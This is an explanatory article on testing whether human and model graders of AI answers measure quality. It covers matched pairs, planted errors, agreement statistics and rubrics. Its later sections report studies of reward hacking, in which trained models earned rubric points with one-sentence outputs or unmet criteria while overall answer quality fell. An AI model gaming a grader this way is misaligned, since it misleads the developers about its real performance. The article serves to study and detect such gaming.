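The rater effect is how much more or less a particular rater likes the phrase than raters usually do, and the pair effect is how much more or less raters like it in a particular pair than they usually do. The model treats both as draws from a larger population. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains the reason with experiments on reasoning, where researchers want to draw conclusions about syllogisms in general, not only the ones they used. A grading team likewise wants to know about answers it hasn't tested. The overall preference, μ, is zero for an even split and 0.20 for a 55% preference, so the usual test of whether μ differs from zero is the right one.

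An analysis that ignores variation between items can show a preference that doesn't exist. *Generalized linear mixed-effects models for studies using different sets of stimuli* reports simulations with no real effect, where a sound test should give a false positive 5% of the time. With 50 participants and 12 items, averaging over items gave false positives 20% to 32% of the time, compared with 6% to 8.5% for mixed models. Those simulations used different items in each condition. Matched pairs should be less affected, because both versions start from the same answer, but the phrase can still help one answer more than another.

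Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) point out in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* that most sample-size formulas don't cover experiments in which a sample of people responds to a sample of items. For reaction times, they recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition, such as 40 people each responding to 40 items. That number doesn't apply to votes, but a team can find its own by simulation. The team assumes a preference and some variation between raters and pairs, repeatedly generates artificial votes, and counts how often the mixed model detects the preference.

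Comparing results before and after a rubric takes more data than either test alone. To detect a fall from 55% to 50%, the team needs about 1,560 independent judgments in each round, twice as many as it needs to detect the 55% alone. If each version is compared with a third answer instead, the team needs a similar number of judgments for each version. A team that finds a significant preference before the rubric and none afterwards still has to test the difference between the two results to show an improvement, since the figures might be 53% and 52%.

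Raters shouldn't see the same pair in both rounds. The team can split the pairs into two sets, give half of the raters the first set before the rubric and the second set after it, and reverse the order for the other half. Keeping some raters on the old method throughout also helps. If those raters' preference for the phrase also falls, practice or boredom may explain the change rather than the rubric.

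### Adding a planted error

Matched pairs test whether raters prefer an answer with a stock phrase when the two answers are otherwise the same. A second set of pairs tests whether raters still prefer the answer with the phrase when the other answer is better. In the café example, one answer could give the correct threshold of 11%, while the other gives 5% and begins with a stock phrase.

The two texts should be the same apart from the error and the phrase. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), researchers had GPT-4.1 write pairs of responses that were identical except for the answer, then checked that the shared text didn't give the answer away. Text with a planted error needs the same check. If both versions show that £3 divided by £2.70 is 1.11, the version with the 5% threshold contradicts itself, and raters can spot the mistake without doing any arithmetic.

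The team also needs pairs in which neither answer has the phrase. Without them, a 33% win rate for the wrong answer could mean that the phrase helped it, or that raters choose that answer 33% of the time whatever the wording. Suppose that 40% of raters notice the error and choose the right answer, and the rest choose at random. Without the phrase, the wrong answer wins 30% of the time. If the phrase raises its share to 55% among raters who missed the error, the wrong answer wins 33% of the time overall. If the wrong answer wins 45% overall, the phrase is probably affecting more than the raters who would have missed the error anyway, and may be stopping some raters from checking.

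Telling a 30% rate from a 40% rate takes about 350 independent judgments of each kind of pair. The team must keep these votes out of its training data because some of them would reward the planted errors.

### Agreement can fall while validity rises

Agreement statistics are not a reliable substitute for this work, because they can move in the wrong direction. Suppose each rater's score is the sum of three independent parts: the answer's quality, with a variance of 1; a liking for a stock phrase, shared by all raters, with a variance of 0.5; and the rater's own noise, with a variance of 1.5. The total variance is then 3.

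Two raters' scores both depend on the quality and the shared liking, so they correlate at (1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.50. Validity, the correlation between a rater's score and the quality, is 1 / √3 = 0.58. If training removes the shared liking, the total variance falls from 3 to 2.5. Agreement drops to 1 / 2.5 = 0.40, while validity rises to 1 / √2.5 = 0.63. A manager who looked only at agreement would conclude that the training had made the raters worse.

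Averaging the scores of five raters divides the noise by five, to 0.3, but leaves the liking as it was:

| | With the shared liking | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Validity of one rater | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Reliability of five raters' average | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Validity of five raters' average | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Limit of validity with ever more raters | 0.82 | 1.00 |

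Although the reliability is 0.83, adding more raters cannot raise the validity above 1 / √1.5 = 0.82 while the raters' liking for stock phrases remains. Three raters without that liking would reach a validity of 0.82.

The liking for the phrase in this example is deliberately strong. If half of all answers contain the phrase, a variance of 0.5 means it adds about 1.4 points, and with this much noise, answers containing it would win about 79% of matched pairs. If they won 55% instead, the phrase would contribute a variance of only about 0.01, and neither agreement nor validity would visibly change. A preference of that size does little harm to a ranking of answers, but training can still amplify it. Matched pairs hold quality constant, so they can detect even a preference this small.

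### What to check the scores against

Matched pairs show whether wording affects a score, but the team has to compare the score with an outside standard to find out whether it measures quality.

A grading scheme is easiest to test on answers that can be checked, for example by redoing a sum, running a program or looking up a date. The team then has to compare the score with the result for each answer separately. Hosking and colleagues cite a study by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. We can't tell from those two figures how often people preferred a wrong answer, because the errors may have been concentrated in the answers they rejected. Raters who do well on sums may still do badly on advice, where there is less to check.

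Where no such check exists, experts can review a sample of answers more slowly than the raters did. Cooper and colleagues have some evidence that extra time helps. They measured how far their main rater's scores were from the group's final average, combining the differences across all their dimensions. The distance was 0.123 for her first scores and 0.077 after she had double-checked most of them, before any discussion. She also had ratings from AI models to compare with her own, but these seemed to help little beyond the double-checking. Some of the improvement would be expected anyway, because the final average includes her own final scores.

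Experts who grade slowly can still share the raters' liking for stock phrases. In the calculation above, if a large panel of experts liked the phrase as much as the raters do, and averaging removed all the noise from the panel's scores, a single rater's scores would correlate 0.71 with the panel's, although their true validity is 0.58. One precaution is to remove the stock phrases from the experts' copies of the answers.

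The third standard is what happens after someone acts on the answer. The café owner can run the two-week trial, and a programmer can see whether the bug comes back. Outcomes take time and depend on much besides the answer. They also exist only for answers that somebody followed, which creates the same problem of restricted range as in hiring. A thumbs-up click records whether the user liked the answer, which is the judgment the team is trying to check, so it doesn't count as an outcome.

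### When nobody knows the right answer

These standards may all be unavailable for questions in ethics or long-term strategy, so researchers often use agreement between raters in place of truth. In their test on 52 critiques, Cooper and colleagues treated the average score after seven to eight hours of discussion as an approximation of the truth. They had told raters to change a score only because of a point about the critique, not merely because others disagreed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that the best achievable correlation with the dataset's ratings is about 0.85, an estimate based on agreement between four to six raters on about 50 arguments. This kind of estimate measures how well anyone could predict the raters' scores. If the raters share a mistake, a grader that repeats it will correlate better with their ratings than one that avoids it.

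Matched pairs still work, because a team can confirm that two answers make the same argument without knowing whether the argument is right. Planted errors also work, because a team that removes a step on which a critique of utilitarianism depends knows the critique is now worse, even if it can't say whether utilitarianism is true.

Another method is to rewrite an answer and see whether a machine grader gives it a different score. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, published in August 2026, describes training the language model Qwen 3.6-27B on expert ratings from Cooper and colleagues' dataset to score a critique with a single digit. On critiques that weren't in the training data, this closed about half the gap between the original model and the stronger Claude Opus 4.8.

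Most of the gain came from recognising bad critiques. In one test set, the expert had rated 58 model-written and 42 human-written critiques 0.1 or lower. The untrained model gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones. After training, it gave none of them such a high score. The untrained model might have been mistaking fluency for quality. However, AI judges had helped select the model-written critiques for the dataset, so the set may contain an unusual number that such judges overrate.

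The trained model might also have learned only to distrust chatbot style. To test this, the researchers had it score rewritten critiques and Mandarin translations. It still did better than the untrained model on the rewrites, but on the translations it did worse in two of five splits of the data. When the researchers trained the model four times as long on one split, its error on the translations fell from 0.084 to 0.055. The error before any training was 0.098. The weaker Mandarin results may come partly from stopping training too early.

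The researchers warn that a model could pass this test by relying on superficial cues that can survive paraphrasing, such as a confident tone or a habit of raising three objections to everything. In their own results, the untrained model's scores hardly changed when critiques were reworded, yet that model gave high marks to many bad critiques. A grader can ignore changes in wording and still be a poor judge. For example, a grader that gave every answer a 3 would pass perfectly.

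The same test works for human raters if the team also measures how much their scores vary when the text stays the same. The team should have some answers scored twice unchanged and others scored once in the original and once in paraphrase, with different raters each time. If scores differ more for the paraphrased answers, wording is affecting the scores. This test can reveal a preference for phrases that nobody thought to put in a matched pair. The team should also use planted errors, because a good grading scheme has to respond to changes in the argument as well as ignore changes in the prose.

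## What structured grading of AI answers has achieved, and how rubrics are gamed

People who grade AI answers with a rubric often agree well about whether an answer does what the user asked, but less well about its style. Nobody seems to have tested the same stock phrases with and without a rubric, so it is still unknown whether a rubric makes graders less susceptible to them. Researchers know more about models trained against a rubric, which can learn to meet the criteria without writing better answers.

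### How far raters agree when they use a rubric

Reassurance that takes the place of help is a problem closely related to stock phrases. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) calls this goal displacement and scores it with a rubric. For example, someone who has just lost a job and has two months of savings might ask what to do first and get a reply about taking time to process the news. To score displacement, raters imagine the reply without its purely supportive sentences. They give it 0 or 1 if the rest is still a complete reply, 2 if the rest is noticeably thin, and 3 if almost nothing remains.

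Two raters from Prolific, who had not helped write the rubric, scored 191 responses on this scale. They also scored how far each response advanced the user's goal and whether it accounted for hard constraints, such as an eligibility cutoff.

Three other studies used people's pass-or-fail judgments. For *TRACE Bench* (2026), seven people decided whether chatbots in role-play conversations had completed each of 600 checklist items. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three people applied checklists to 100 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair came from a model told to act as, for example, a cardiologist. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians who had applied written criteria to medical answers.

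| Study | What people judged | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Ariel and Laban | Advances the user's goal | Weighted kappa 0.888 |
| Ariel and Laban | Takes account of constraints | Weighted kappa 0.891 |
| Ariel and Laban | Reassurance displaces help | Weighted kappa 0.786 |
| *TRACE Bench* | Role-play checklist items | Fleiss' kappa 0.73 |
| Ji and colleagues | Checklist items of several kinds | Cohen's kappa 0.619 |
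| Borgohain and Mariathas | Medical criteria | Kappa of about 0.37 |

These figures aren't directly comparable. Ariel and Laban's kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a one-point difference counts a ninth as much as a three-point difference. Fleiss' kappa extends ordinary kappa to more than two raters. The last figure is a rough calculation from published totals. Typically two physicians graded each case, meaning one criterion applied to one answer. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases, so they agreed on about 78%. Since they passed 77% of the criteria, they would have agreed on about 65% by chance.

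Borgohain and Mariathas also cite HealthBench's own paper for a range of 55% to 75% in agreement between physicians. That is lower than expected from the split rate, so the two figures probably use different measures.

Ariel and Laban report a second set of agreement figures, for six raters, two of them language models. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.715 for advancing the goal, 0.737 for constraints and 0.648 for displacement. Including the models probably caused much of the drop from the first set. On displacement, the outside raters' average scores had a weighted kappa of 0.818 with the authors' scores, but only 0.493 with the models' average.

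A high kappa can also come from an easier task. *RubRIX* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 among three of its authors, but they were checking whether a model's verdicts looked right. Someone who reads a verdict first may accept it even if they would have scored the answer differently without it.

Style is harder to agree on. Ji and colleagues report weak agreement between people on two of their style dimensions, tone and consistency of style. Their published figures for each dimension measure agreement between one person at a time and a model. Kappa ranged from 0.06 to 0.51 for consistency of style and from 0.77 to 0.83 for how well an answer reflected its assigned persona. Raters judging persona have something definite to compare the answer with, which raters judging consistency of style lack.

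*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about online privacy and security, shows a similar gap. A model's scores correlated 0.96 with experts' scores on factual criteria and 0.78 on tone and delivery. Both correlations are probably slightly inflated, because the team kept adjusting the instructions until the correlation stopped improving.

Some disagreement among graders comes from the question rather than the rubric. In HealthBench, physicians had about 2.5 times the odds of disagreeing when a question lacked context or was ambiguous, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. A grading team can address this by adding missing facts to its questions, though missing context and ambiguity explain only about 3% of the variance.

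Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 81.8% of the variation in the physicians' verdicts to individual cases and treat it as noise. But their model has no term for the quality of the answer, so that share also includes real differences in quality. How often the physicians split implies that disagreement accounts for roughly 60% of the total variation.

Ariel and Laban's scores also cast some doubt on the idea that human voters reward empty warmth. Models that did well on Chatbot Arena let reassurance displace help less often (a correlation of −0.706 across 15 models). In one openly available model family, displacement among distressed users facing a hard constraint fell from 52.3% to 13.8% after direct preference optimisation. More capable models may be better at both winning votes and giving advice, but voters evidently don't reward reassurance so strongly that it crowds out help.

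### Grading with and without a rubric

High agreement among raters with a rubric doesn't show that the rubric caused it. Testing that would require the same people to grade comparable answers without one, and such comparisons are scarce. *Consultation Checklists* (2022) found much higher agreement on machine-written medical notes than an earlier study in which raters only counted errors. But the two studies used different notes and different numbers of raters, so the checklist may not explain all of the difference.

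In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced raters chose the better answer in 100 pairs. They matched the reference verdict 92.0% of the time with rubrics written by people, but struggled with rubrics written by a model. The human-written rubrics come from the same dataset as the reference verdicts, which may have given those rubrics an advantage. Still, the result suggests that a poor rubric can mislead careful raters. Since no raters worked without a rubric, we can't tell whether the poor rubrics were worse than none.

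Researchers have run the comparison more often with model graders, with mixed results. In *ResearchQA* (2025), experts agreed with each other on 84% of preferences. The best model fell short of that by 12.7 percentage points without rubrics and by 9.6 with them. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists brought two models closer to human judgments and moved a third model further away. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer rubric wording made model graders agree more with each other but no more with people. A team that revises its own rubric until its raters agree could get the same result.

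No study appears to have measured how much stock phrases raise the scores people give with and without a rubric. The claim that rubrics reduce the effect is therefore inferred from hiring research and from data on how often raters agree. Agreement is weak evidence, because raters who all like a phrase also agree. The deletion test is a promising way to make raters look past supportive sentences, but Ariel and Laban didn't compare it with ordinary grading. The test also wouldn't remove empty sentences that aren't supportive, such as "There are several key factors to consider here".

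### A perfect score for one sentence

A rubric gives a model new targets. Suppose one criterion is worth a tenth of the total score and a stock disclaimer always satisfies it. If the developer uses the rubric score, from 0 to 1, as the reward, the disclaimer adds 0.1 to the reward. A 52.4% preference among voters produces about the same reward difference, so training can amplify the disclaimer as much as it would a phrase with that preference.

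In an extreme case from privacy research, Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026, *ACTG-ARL*) wanted a model to write artificial abstracts of biology papers that researchers could share in place of sensitive text. Each abstract had to match eight requested attributes, such as the organism studied and the goal of the research. A second model identified the attributes of each abstract, and the first model's reward was the share that matched the request.

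During training, the writing model began to produce single sentences. One of them, about memory in fruit flies, scored 8 out of 8 on the reward even though it wasn't an abstract. A standard measure of how closely generated text resembles real text also fell sharply.

Some of the eight points were easy to get. One attribute was that the study mentioned no specific disease, so any text that left diseases out would earn that point. Another was that the study relied on repeated tests of cells or animals. The sentence doesn't mention any such tests, so the grader must have inferred them.

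The grader was a language model, so the case doesn't show that people would have given the same marks. A person would see at once that one sentence isn't an abstract, but none of the eight criteria would let them record that.

### Credit for criteria the answer hasn't met

The most detailed study of this problem is by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric, and used either a weak or a strong model as the grader. For checking, they had a panel of three more capable models. They then looked at criteria that the training grader had begun to credit since the last check, and counted how many the whole panel rejected:

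| Grader used in training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

When the model was trained with the weak grader, most of the apparent progress late in training was false. The medical model's score on HealthBench, which was not used in training, peaked at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain, while the weak grader's scores had kept rising.

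Mahmoud and colleagues used a model to help sort 53,447 of these mistaken credits by cause. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion required several things and the answer included only some of them. In 34.6%, the grader credited something the answer had left unsaid, as with the fruit-fly sentence. In the other 29.4%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three causes accounted for nearly the same shares of each grader's mistakes.

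People make at least one of these mistakes too. Cooper and colleagues noticed that knowledgeable raters credit a vague critique with the good argument it points towards. Mahmoud and colleagues' study had no human graders, so we can't tell from it how often people would do this, but the three causes are still useful for a trainer to look for.

### Faults the rubric doesn't mention

A stricter grader fixed only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the medical model trained with the strong grader against the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it judged by the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them.

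On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance, 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.02 for overall quality.

The weighting of the rubrics probably explains this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that required correctness or the absence of a fault carried 8.6%. Training raised the share of criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind, while the share for the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The facts and warnings a good answer should include are easy to list, but nobody can list every way an answer might mislead. A boilerplate disclaimer satisfies a criterion for including a warning, just as "results may vary" satisfied the original criterion in the café example.

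The evidence for this explanation is correlational, since Mahmoud and colleagues didn't rebalance the rubrics and train again. They also trained only once in each setting. The panel's verdicts without rubrics are an imperfect standard too, because the panel rated conciseness and relevance as well as overall quality, which may have made it harsher on long answers.

### Specific criteria and penalties

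Writing separate criteria for each question keeps any one sentence from earning points everywhere. For *HelpBench*, experts wrote such criteria for 450 questions and worked in pairs to check each other's criteria. Specific criteria probably make stock phrases less useful, but they don't prevent gaming, because the rubrics that were gamed in Mahmoud and colleagues' study were already specific to each question.

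Answers can also be specific without being well supported. When Ji and colleagues told one large model to answer as an expert, 7.3% of its responses failed a check for unsupported details. Nearly a third of the failures were statistics and a quarter were named people or institutions. (The check didn't establish that the details were false.)

Another response is to penalise mistakes, but the effect depends on how the points are counted. One sample question in *HelpBench* is how a bridge, a kind of entry point to the anonymity network Tor, can hide someone's use of Tor. Its rubric gives 5, 5 and 3 points for including three facts, and lists two errors worth 3 and 5 points. Meiklejohn and colleagues add points for each error an answer avoids, so the maximum is 21, leaving aside the points for delivery. An answer that said nothing would get 8 of those 21 points, or 38%, for avoiding both errors.

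*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the more usual formula, which subtracts points for errors and divides by the points available for good content. The empty answer gets zero under that formula. An answer with all three facts and the worse error gets 8 out of 13, or 62%, compared with 76% under the *HelpBench* rule. Adding points for avoided errors does little harm in comparisons of finished models that all try to answer, but in training it would reward a model for saying less.

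Under either formula, an answer can fail a critical criterion and make up the lost points on easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* considers grouping criteria so that an answer gets credit only if it meets the whole group. The drawback is that grading errors accumulate. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) gives the example of ten checks that each wrongly fail 5% of correct answers. If the errors are independent, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of correct answers pass all ten, though no single check looks faulty. It is safer to group only the two or three criteria an answer must meet to be useful, and to add up the scores on the rest as usual.

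### Keeping some criteria out of training

A model can't learn to satisfy criteria that never affect its reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) applies a weaker version of this idea by leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model is seldom graded on the same set of criteria twice. This may make it less likely to rely on one narrow trick. But an answer that meets six of ten equally weighted criteria still scores 60% on average when graded on a random five, so adding a phrase that satisfies another criterion would raise its expected score.

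*Rubric Dropout* measures gaming by having a stronger model grade the same answers and counting the criteria that only the training grader credits. It acknowledges that the stronger grader is "not ground truth". The comparison also can't detect faults that the rubric doesn't cover, since both graders apply the same criteria.

A rubric that a developer keeps out of training entirely is a better check, though it can have the same gaps. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, HealthBench scores exposed the weak grader. With the strong grader, the medical model's HealthBench score rose until the end of training, yet the panel liked that model less than the original when judging without rubrics. HealthBench also gives 76.1% of its weight to things an answer should contain. A team that withholds criteria should therefore choose ones that test for faults, such as false claims and padding.

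Hu and colleagues instead mixed the reward with training on full-length examples, choosing from several drafts the one that best matched the requested attributes. The model's text stayed close to real abstracts and matched the attributes about as well as text from the model trained on reward alone. This method works when a developer has examples of good text, but the model will also learn any stock phrases they contain.

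### Revising the rubric and keeping an overall score

A rubric that works at first may stop working as the model adapts, so developers have to revise it. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to find and repair a rubric's faults before training begins. This can't catch every habit a model develops later, so developers also need to know when a habit starts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a model grader so they can see when the model being trained begins to exploit those biases. They use this setup to test an automatic detector that reads training logs.

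Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second grader. They have the model write answers while it is shown the rubric, then measure how much less likely it would be to write them without it. This gap narrows as the model learns the rubric. In all four main runs, it was narrowest within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's rubric scores peaked. With the strong grader, though, the gap kept narrowing while the answers got worse in the panel's overall judgment. The signal can show when a model has stopped learning the rubric, but it doesn't measure whether following the rubric makes the answers better.

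There is little evidence that revising a rubric periodically helps, and revision makes progress harder to track because scores from the old and new versions aren't comparable. A team can rescore a fixed set of old answers after each revision to see how much the scores have shifted. It should also read the highest-scoring answers from each round. If the same sentence earns points on unrelated questions, the criterion that rewards it needs rewriting.

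The best evidence supports keeping an overall score alongside the scores for each criterion, because judging without rubrics revealed the decline in Mahmoud and colleagues' trained model. Some difference between the two kinds of score is normal. On one essay question in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026), people's holistic and criterion-by-criterion scores had a rank correlation of 0.656, meaning that the two sets of scores put about 83% of pairs of essays in the same order, ignoring ties. A gap that widens from one round of training to the next is a better warning sign than the presence of a gap.

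For this purpose, the overall score should come from people who haven't seen the rubric, because those who have may just add up its criteria. Without the rubric, though, raters can again be swayed by stock phrases, so their score isn't automatically the one to believe. The team should also keep the overall score out of the reward, or the model will learn to raise that score too and the team will lose its warning.
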